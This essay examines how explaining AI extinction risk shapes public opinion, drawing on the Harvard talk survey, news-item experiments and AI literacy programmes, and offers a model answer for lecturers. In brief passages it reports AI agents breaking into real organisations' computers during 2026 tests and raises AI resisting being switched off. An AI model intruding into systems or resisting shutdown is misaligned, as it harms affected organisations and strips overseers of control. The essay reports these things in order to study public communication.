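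When one of the courses changed a particular belief, it was usually one the teaching had addressed. Pupils who saw a chatbot perform poorly became less worried that AI was taking people's work, and adults who studied the ethics of AI became more suspicious of the organisations that use it. General teaching can therefore probably reduce fear of being replaced, at least while the software's faults are easy to see, and it can make people feel more positive about AI. It may not reduce worries about privacy, which are as common among heavy users of AI as among people who never use it, and it can increase distrust of companies and governments.

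A course on AI that never mentions extinction will most likely leave people's fear of it about the same. It might reduce the fear if people see AI make silly mistakes and find the idea of a takeover absurd, or increase it if they learn how quickly those mistakes are disappearing. But after a public lecture at Harvard about the danger itself, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's estimates of the risk went up.

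## What happens when the risk of extinction is explained to people

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, based on his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and the moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the talk and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On average, people left thinking extinction more likely than when they arrived. Researchers who used news articles, videos and headlines instead of a speaker got similar results. Explaining the danger seems to make people more worried about it, at least immediately afterwards. Explaining the arguments that extinction is unlikely might make them less worried, but nobody seems to have tested that.

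### The talk at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, using objections gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of these people, 89 answered both times.

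The median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% after it, but 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. If each person's estimate was the midpoint of the range they chose, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median can jump 20 points when only a few people move from one range to the next, because it depends only on the person in the middle.

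The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the argument. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Already heard or read | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

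Before the talk, people who knew the argument well and people who didn't gave similar estimates of the risk. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a large increase for an hour with one speaker.

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the objections. The experts may also have already considered most of what was in the talk.

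The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate was about 50% before the talk, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 on a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. The talk might have affected people who think the whole idea is silly differently, but few of them would attend. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and those whom Soares failed to convince may have been less inclined to fill in the second.

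The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some of the rise may have come from thinking about the question for an hour, or from a wish to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares helped to write the study and wants the public to share his view. People rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed what they counted as "a little".

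### Articles, videos and headlines

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the risk better known, has tested news items in the same before-and-after way. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes the first round, in December 2022, when 500 American and Dutch participants each read one article or watched one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

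The participants also listed the three most likely causes of extinction before and after reading the article. AI appeared for the first time or moved higher on about 40% of the lists. This is weak evidence that they changed their minds, because anyone who has just read about AI causing extinction will think of AI when asked for causes, whether or not they believed the article.

The second round, reported in Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, took place in April 2023 and tested seven items, each on 50 Americans. The table shows the approximate average changes.

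| Item | Estimated chance of extinction | Concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 |
| CNBC | +9 points | +1.3 |
| CNN | +9 points | +1.5 |
| *The Economist* | +8 points | +1.5 |
| Fox News video | +8 points | +0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | +4 points | +0.9 |

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks people respond more to sources they trust. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with under 60% for Fox News. This matches the figures for concern, but the Fox video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did. The items also differed in content, and with 50 people for each, their order could be largely due to chance.

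Neither round had a control group, and both measured people's views straight after they read the article or watched the video. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such a change in views lasts.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports a more dramatic result, with 79% of respondents saying they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after about three minutes of reading. But they were reporting their own change of mind, and someone who has just read a warning may feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer. Asking the same question twice, as at Harvard, is a better method.

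The best-designed experiments are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. They divided participants at random into four groups:

- five headlines, with opening lines, warning that AI could be a catastrophe for humanity
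- five about present harms such as bias and misinformation
- five about the benefits of AI
- no headlines at all

ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read nothing, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the scale, the effect was too small to be clear after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

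These effects are small, like the others. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range, and average estimates rose by 6 or 7 points out of 100 both at Harvard and in the Observatory's first round. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the results from the studies without control groups weren't wildly exaggerated.

The way someone explains the risk may matter too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends vivid stories, particularly ones that put a human face on the danger, as film-makers do. It adds that such stories can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

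Many people now hear the argument in videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science show, and the episode got 1.8 million views. If videos still affect people as they did in 2022, campaigns like this could raise public concern slightly. But people who choose to watch a science video may react differently from people whom researchers pay to watch one.

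### The missing test of reassurance

The studies above all tested warnings. The direct test of the education argument would instead be to give some people the sceptics' case and see whether their estimates of the risk fall.

The closest thing to reassurance is the headlines about AI's benefits in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Their article is about whether warnings distract people, so they don't discuss whether the good news changed anyone's view of extinction. Good news about AI also isn't an argument that AI is safe. A headline about an AI that makes medical discoveries could reassure one reader and alarm another.

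Field also ran an experiment in which AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention extinction. So even the experts weren't given a passage arguing that the fear was mistaken.

In a proper test, researchers would give one group the case made by sceptics such as Kapoor and his colleagues, another group Soares's case, a third group both and a fourth something unrelated. They would question everyone again a month later. Reassurance might well work, because most people have probably heard few good arguments on either side. But a lecturer can't explain why AI won't destroy humanity without mentioning the possibility, and YouGov's surveys suggest that naming a cause of extinction is enough to make people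 more concerned about it.

Even a clear result would show only which talk was more persuasive. If the warning raised estimates by seven points and the reassurance lowered them by seven, people might simply have believed whichever speaker they heard.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who considers such talk a diversion used by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar complaint, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

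Reading about AI catastrophe probably doesn't make individuals take AI's present harms less seriously, although some critics say it does. In the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop.

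In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. But participants in the experiments were asked about likelihood and impact, not worry. They thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe but rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd if they took the word "catastrophe" literally.

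Even if individuals aren't distracted, governments and charities might be, because their money and time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave this open. There is some evidence against such distraction. In October 2023, five months after the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said he was wrong about both individuals and the groups that try to influence policy.

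### Helplessness and inaction

Another possible drawback is that people who believe the warning will do nothing, because the problem seems too big for them. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology entrepreneur, argues that a story needs someone to rescue if it is to move people to act. A story in which everyone dies has no one to rescue and gives the listener no part to play.

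Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three other reasons why warnings of extinction might not lead to action:

- People who are reminded of death tend to defend the beliefs they already have and dismiss the reminder.
- People underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, so a forecast of very rapid progress in AI feels unrealistic.
- People engage less with dangers that are unlike anything in their own experience.

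All three come from research on other subjects, and they don't always apply. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in rousing the public because viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By that reasoning, warnings about AI may have become more effective since the agent incidents of summer 2026.

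They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth.

This method can only rank messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to write to their representatives. Participants only had to choose between sentences. Wording also mattered, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. Only three messages were about extinction, so a badly written one could have pulled down that theme too.

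A trial of 3,467 British adults provides better evidence, because it gave them the chance to sign a real petition for regulating AI. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, had planned such experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises the results, published in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned participants to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed the petition. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

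An index like this compares harms with one another, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people acted, or that reading about extinction discouraged anyone from acting. The essay's account of other people's research is also not fully reliable. It reports that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI had halved in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, wrote that such concern was holding steady at around 60%.

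*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, and a local council can refuse a data centre, whereas nobody in London can stop superintelligence on their own. But the comparison does support the point about helplessness, because people seem readier to act when they can see what their action would achieve.

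Economic theory offers a different reason for inaction. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. This could happen because reducing the risk by one percentage point adds fewer expected years when the risk is higher. If the chance of extinction is 2% every year, humanity can expect to last another 50 years, and cutting the chance to 1% adds 50 more. If the chance is 6%, humanity can expect to last about 17 years, and cutting it to 5% adds only about three.

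This result comes from a model of incentives, not from observing frightened people. The arithmetic also assumes that the danger stays the same every year. Many people who warn about AI think the danger is concentrated in the period when companies first build superintelligence. If so, getting through that period safely would remove most of the risk at once, and a bigger danger would be a stronger reason to invest in avoiding it.

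### Anxiety and violence

Researchers know little about whether these warnings distress people. The Harvard survey and the Observatory's tests measured probability estimates, priority and concern, but not distress. A person can raise their estimate from 50% to 70% without becoming distressed. Few Americans told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that they worried a lot about AI in daily life, but some of those few could be suffering badly. Researchers could identify such people by following an audience for several weeks after a talk and asking about their sleep and mood.

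Violence, which Bengio feared in 2015, is a rarer but serious harm. On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". That incident ended without violence or an arrest.

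It is hard to tell how much the warnings of extinction contributed to the threats. Ellis and colleagues link the threats to growing opposition to AI in general, including anger about jobs and about who profits. One man accused of threatening the children of Anthropic's staff was angry about an alleged theft. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the man's mental health emerged at a July hearing.

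Tens of millions of Americans think AI is likely to cause extinction, and hardly any have attacked anyone. But the possible targets are few and easy to identify, so even a tiny proportion of violent believers is dangerous to them. A speaker who thinks the danger of extinction is real can reduce the risk of violence by telling the audience what they can usefully do about that danger, and by saying plainly that violence is wrong and would not make AI safer.

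### Support for precaution

The main benefit claimed for explaining the risk is that people will support measures to reduce it. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. In *Effective AI Outreach*, 80% of respondents said a few minutes of reading had made them more supportive of federal regulation, though this result has the same weakness as the figure for concern.

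Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that people who are aware of the risk often support far-reaching rules, such as a government-imposed pause. So do some people who are unaware of it. Awareness may not cause this support, since people who already distrust AI companies may be more likely both to notice the warnings and to want strict rules.

The warnings may influence politicians more than the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three at ControlAI used the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. The essay calls this work crucial, though it argues that extinction is the wrong message for the general public.

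The value of more public support for precaution depends on the precaution and on how large the danger is. Independent safety tests would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity, because they could also catch ordinary faults. A long pause in AI development would delay new medicines as well as new dangers, so it is much harder to justify to someone who thinks extinction very unlikely. The great majority of Americans already support independent safety standards, so explaining the risk of extinction can't add much support for them, but it could change how many people want a pause.

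## What public education about AI teaches and how it could take up the question

The best-known programmes for teaching the public about AI focus mostly on how it works, how to use it well and how it can treat people unfairly. They teach much less about whether it will end civilisation.

The table below compares six of them. *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), by Duri Long and Brian Magerko of the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists what an AI-literate person should be able to do. AI4K12 is a set of guidelines for American schools from two professional associations, one of AI researchers and one of computer science teachers. Elements of AI is a free online course by the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission wrote the AI Literacy Framework for schools. Article 4 of the EU's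 AI Act concerns training at work. The last is an executive order by President Trump on AI in American education.

| Programme | Date | Reach | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Magerko's competencies | 2020 | Researchers and course designers | Appears in a list of ethical issues |
| AI4K12 | Began in 2018 | American schools, all ages | Not one of its five "big ideas" |
| Elements of AI | 2018 | More than a million sign-ups from over 170 countries | Last chapter dismisses it |
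| AI Literacy Framework | June 2026 | Primary and secondary schools that choose to use it | Not among the ethical topics in the launch announcement |
| Article 4 of the AI Act | In force since February 2025, changed in July 2026 | Staff who work with AI in the EU | Covers "possible harm" without giving details |
| US executive order | April 2025 | Federal agencies, schools and teachers | Not mentioned |

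### What the programmes teach

Long and Magerko list 17 competencies, including distinguishing general AI from narrow AI, knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses, and imagining future uses of AI and their effects. Under ethics, they mention privacy, bias, jobs and the singularity, the point at which machines would improve themselves beyond human control. They also advise teachers to expect pupils to have sensational ideas from popular media and to build on those ideas, which is better than telling a pupil that the question is silly.

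AI4K12's five big ideas cover how computers sense the world, reason about it, learn from data and interact with people, and how AI affects society. A teacher could discuss extinction as part of AI's effects on society but doesn't have to.

The last chapter of the Helsinki course, Elements of AI, does take up the question. It describes the Terminator, explains the worry about superintelligence and treats both as science fiction, mainly because the methods in the course, such as fitting a line to data, could not turn into a conscious mind by accident. It doesn't claim that human-level AI is impossible, only that it won't emerge from applying narrow methods to practical problems. This was reasonable to teach in 2018, but companies are now trying to build general AI on purpose, so the lesson no longer answers the people who are worried.

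*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), a new school framework, has four parts, called Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. In the announcement of the final version, which has the same title, Rowe (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. Rowe lists the framework's ethical topics as fairness, bias, transparency, privacy, accountability and environmental impact. One of the seven competences under Engage with AI is to describe how AI systems work in language that clears up common misconceptions. A teacher could use this to explain how a chatbot differs from Skynet. But a teacher with no other material might treat every fear of extinction as a misconception, although part of that fear is a forecast that experts dispute.

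Rowe also says pupils will learn that AI "cannot replace human judgment, care, or relationships". That is easy to defend as a view about how people ought to use AI, but it may turn out to be wrong as a prediction. Schools don't have to adopt the framework, but many probably will, because the OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in its international PISA survey in 2029, and teachers tend to teach what the test covers.

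Article 4 applies to companies that provide AI systems and to anyone who uses AI professionally, even a freelancer who drafts a client proposal with an AI assistant (9am.works, 2026). They had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July. Now they only have to "take measures to support" it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

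AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the new wording as pragmatic. That is a fair view, because there is no agreed test of how much literacy is enough. But an employer may now be able to comply with a short course that teaches very little. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission must publish practical examples, which could raise the standard.

For a bank's staff, the relevant harm under Article 4 is probably an unfair loan decision. For staff at a company that builds the most advanced models, it could reasonably include losing control of those models. But the duty does not extend to teaching the general public.

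American policy is mainly about jobs and competition with other countries. Trump's executive order set up a White House task force and a national AI contest for students, and told agencies to give priority to training teachers. Stanford HAI distinguishes AI literacy, which includes knowing the risks of using AI, from AI education, which adds the technical skills to build it. The order promotes both, to prepare a workforce that can use and develop AI.

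Schools have good reasons to leave extinction out of a course on AI. Lessons are short, few teachers have studied the subject, and pupils will encounter a biased or mistaken AI long before a superintelligence. But pupils ask about extinction anyway, and if the course doesn't address it, they get the teacher's personal opinion.

### What AI100 said in 2026

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, who wrote "The Terminator Is BS", chaired the 12-person panel, and Toby Walsh was a member again.

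Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the AI100 report's twelve takeaways. In 2021 the panel thought that the public was starting to move beyond fears of the Terminator. The new panel writes that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". That takeaway doesn't name the risks, and other takeaways concern cyber attacks, military AI and fabricated video, so the panel isn't endorsing the fear of extinction. But its statement makes it harder to reassure the public by contrasting science fiction with reality, as Dileep George did in 2015.

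None of the twelve takeaways offers advice on teaching the public. The closest is a complaint that AI is changing billions of lives, "yet the public has had little say in how it is developed and deployed". Either the conversations with the public that the 2021 panel recommended didn't happen, or they had little influence on the companies.

The panel is also frank about how badly experts have predicted AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the page for a talk Wooldridge gave at Stanford eight days after the report was published, says he would ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling means building AI with ever more data and computing power. The panel writes of its own work, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," as quoted in Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026).

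The two panels agree that the future of AI depends on human decisions. The new panel sees the use of AI as a collective choice rather than a technological inevitability, according to the summary of a *Financial Times* article linked from the Stanford page. In 2021 AI100 called the opposite view a "dangerous illusion". A lecturer can make this point without taking a side on extinction, and it reminds people who feel helpless that laws and company decisions can change what happens.

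### Teaching limits or teaching trends

Lessons about AI's present limits help people use it carefully. For example, people who know that a chatbot can invent a legal case are more likely to check its answer before sending it to a judge. But these lessons go out of date, and people who still rely on them may be unprepared for what AI can do next.

Teachers could instead show how AI's capabilities are changing by giving the same task to models released in different years and letting the class compare the results. Someone repeating the Palermo workshop today could show pupils how ChatGPT failed in 2023, then let them try the same instructions on a current model.

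A trend can mislead pupils as badly as a list can. Pupils who see a steep curve may assume that it will continue, and that everything else is progressing as fast as software. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a good warning against this. A teacher can reduce the problem by showing a failed forecast next to a successful one, and by dating every claim about what AI can't do. This takes longer than teaching a list, but it helps pupils update what they know after the course ends.

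### Whether to aim for calm

Someone who teaches young children, or speaks to a person who can't sleep for worry, has good reason to be reassuring. Explaining the argument that AI could cause human extinction tends to raise people's estimates of the risk, and an anxious child can do nothing to reduce it.

A speaker who aims to calm an audience may start to choose facts for their effect. In 1990 John Gummer, then Britain's agriculture minister, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe during an outbreak of mad cow disease. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Gummer had shown more certainty than the science justified, and people still cite the episode as a reason to distrust official reassurance. An AI lecturer who promised in 2025 that AI systems would stay inside their test environments would have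 had a similar problem in the summer of 2026.

Defenders of reassurance could reply that even an attempt to tell the whole truth is selective, since every speaker has to leave something out. That is true, but a speaker can still give only reassurance that is accurate and worth saying even if it calms nobody. A teacher can honestly tell a child that the program on the classroom tablet is not going to hurt everyone, but not that scientists have AI under control, because many of those scientists say they don't.

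### Presenting expert disagreement

The 2021 panel warned educators against pretending there is a single neutral view of AI. Many teachers will be uncomfortable with this, because a debate between experts can leave an audience thinking that nobody knows anything. It can also create false balance, as when newspapers gave a few doubters of climate change as much space as the great majority of climate scientists, and readers came away thinking the science was less settled than it was.

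Climate science is a poor comparison, though, because AI researchers are divided about extinction. A lecturer who presented either side as the consensus would be misinforming people. But the lecturer can state what both sides accept, including that Skynet is a poor guide to AI risk, and present only the forecasts as disputed.

A lecture is also more useful if it explains what Hinton and LeCun disagree about, and not only that they disagree. One example is whether small failures will come early enough for engineers to learn from them. Listeners who know this can look for evidence on that question in the news, and don't have to pick the scientist who seems more trustworthy.

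### Lectures and citizens' assemblies

A lecturer chooses the subject, which may not be what worries someone who asks whether AI will destroy civilisation. The simplest remedy is to ask people what they have in mind before answering.

A citizens' assembly gives the public a larger role. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members have time to question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then give their conclusions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a similar exercise online with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants in each country thought it acceptable for chatbots to be humanlike and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew.

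The exercise shows that ordinary people can reach a considered view on a question about AI. But Meta sponsored it, and it covered how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build superintelligence. Whoever sets an assembly's agenda has a good deal of control over its conclusions. The same autumn, a panel of 11 members of the British public followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Given a broader subject, they asked for a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part.

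Assemblies are also expensive and reach few people. Supporters can reply that an assembly doesn't need to reach everyone if politicians listen to it, and that people may trust a conclusion more when it comes from people like themselves. Some people do want the public to have a larger role. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

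An assembly can say how much risk people are willing to accept, and in return for what. That is a question about values, on which computer scientists have no special authority. But the assembly's members can't find out by deliberating whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off. The two formats therefore work best together, with experts explaining the evidence and the public deciding what to do about it.

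### Who should teach

AI companies pay for a lot of teaching about AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a $23 million academy to train 400,000 teachers over five years, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CodeAI, formerly Code.org, supported the work on the new school framework, and its largest donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Dozens of companies signed a White House pledge in 2025 to give schools money, technology and training.

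A company that pays for a course may want pupils to become customers, and is unlikely to want a lesson on whether the company should exist. It doesn't have to censor anything, because a course spent entirely on writing good prompts leaves no time for that question. The 2021 AI100 panel raised a related concern about "ethics-washing", in which companies talk about ethics to avoid regulation.

Excluding the companies would also have drawbacks. Their staff know the most advanced systems best, and many schools can't afford to train teachers without outside money. Other educators have interests too. Universities take money from AI companies, and groups that campaign about extinction want their audiences to become more worried.

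A school can take an AI company's money without letting the company write the lessons. The school can tell pupils who paid, and ask someone who doubts the danger and a researcher who worries about it to check the material before anyone teaches it. AI companies should want this too, because most Americans have little or no trust in those companies' leaders, and an accurate lesson may persuade fewer people if it carries a company's logo.

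### An answer to "Will AI destroy civilisation?"

A lecturer asked the question at the end of a talk has about a minute to respond. The answer below takes roughly that long to say and distinguishes the film from the argument, today's AI from future AI, and facts from forecasts.

> Nobody knows, but it's a reasonable question. An AI could be dangerous without a robot body or any hatred of people, unlike the machines in The Terminator. Many researchers worry that companies may build AI that is far better than us at planning before anyone knows how to make it pursue the goals we intend. Today's AI is very unlikely to end civilisation, partly because it is still poor at strategy. But it is improving fast, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Some experts expect engineers to fix problems as they appear, while others fear that we might not recover from the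 first big failure. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, though that figure is an opinion and not a measurement. Whoever is right, independent safety tests would help, and you can ask your representatives to require them.

The table gives the reason for each sentence, with the objections to expect.

| Sentence | Why it is there | A sceptic's objection | A worried researcher's objection |
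|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows…" | It answers the question directly and takes the person seriously | It makes a remote possibility sound like an even bet | It is too relaxed about something that could kill everyone |
| "The Terminator…" | It sets the film aside without dismissing the worry | It talks about "a dangerous AI" as though one were on the way | People may conclude that AI would never resist us, when it could resist being switched off |
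| "What worries…" | It gives the researchers' argument in its simplest form | It assumes that better planning brings power over people | "May" is too weak, since companies say they are trying to build such an AI |
| "Today's AI…" | It gives the reassurance that the evidence supports | It should come first, because it is what the listener most needs to hear | Tests can miss dangerous behaviour, and the claim could be wrong within months |
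| "But it is improving…" | It stops people from thinking that today's limits are permanent | Nobody died, and Anthropic saw no sign that its models had goals of their own | It leaves out that the companies discovered several break-ins only afterwards |
| "Experts disagree…" | It moves from facts to forecasts and explains the dispute | It gives speculation the same weight as normal engineering | It makes a hope sound like a plan |
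| "In a 2023 survey…" | Many people want a number, and this one comes with a warning | Skilled forecasters gave a far lower figure, 0.38% | The average answer was 16%, and the survey is old |
| "Whoever is right…" | It gives the listener something useful to do | Testing costs money and may favour large companies | Tests are not enough if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence |

No wording will satisfy both critics, but some of their objections are easier to meet than others. The sceptic is right that a single survey figure gives a false impression of agreement, so a lecturer with another ten seconds should add the forecasters' estimate. The worried researcher is right about the late discoveries, which a few extra words would cover. Whether "nobody knows" is too alarming or too relaxed depends on how likely extinction is, and the two critics disagree about that.

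The lecturer should check the sentences about today's AI, the incidents and the survey before every talk, because new evidence could make any of them wrong. Nobody has tested this answer on an audience. It might calm someone who expected killer robots, and it would probably make someone who had never thought about the question slightly more worried. To find out, a lecturer could survey the audience before and after the talk, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard.
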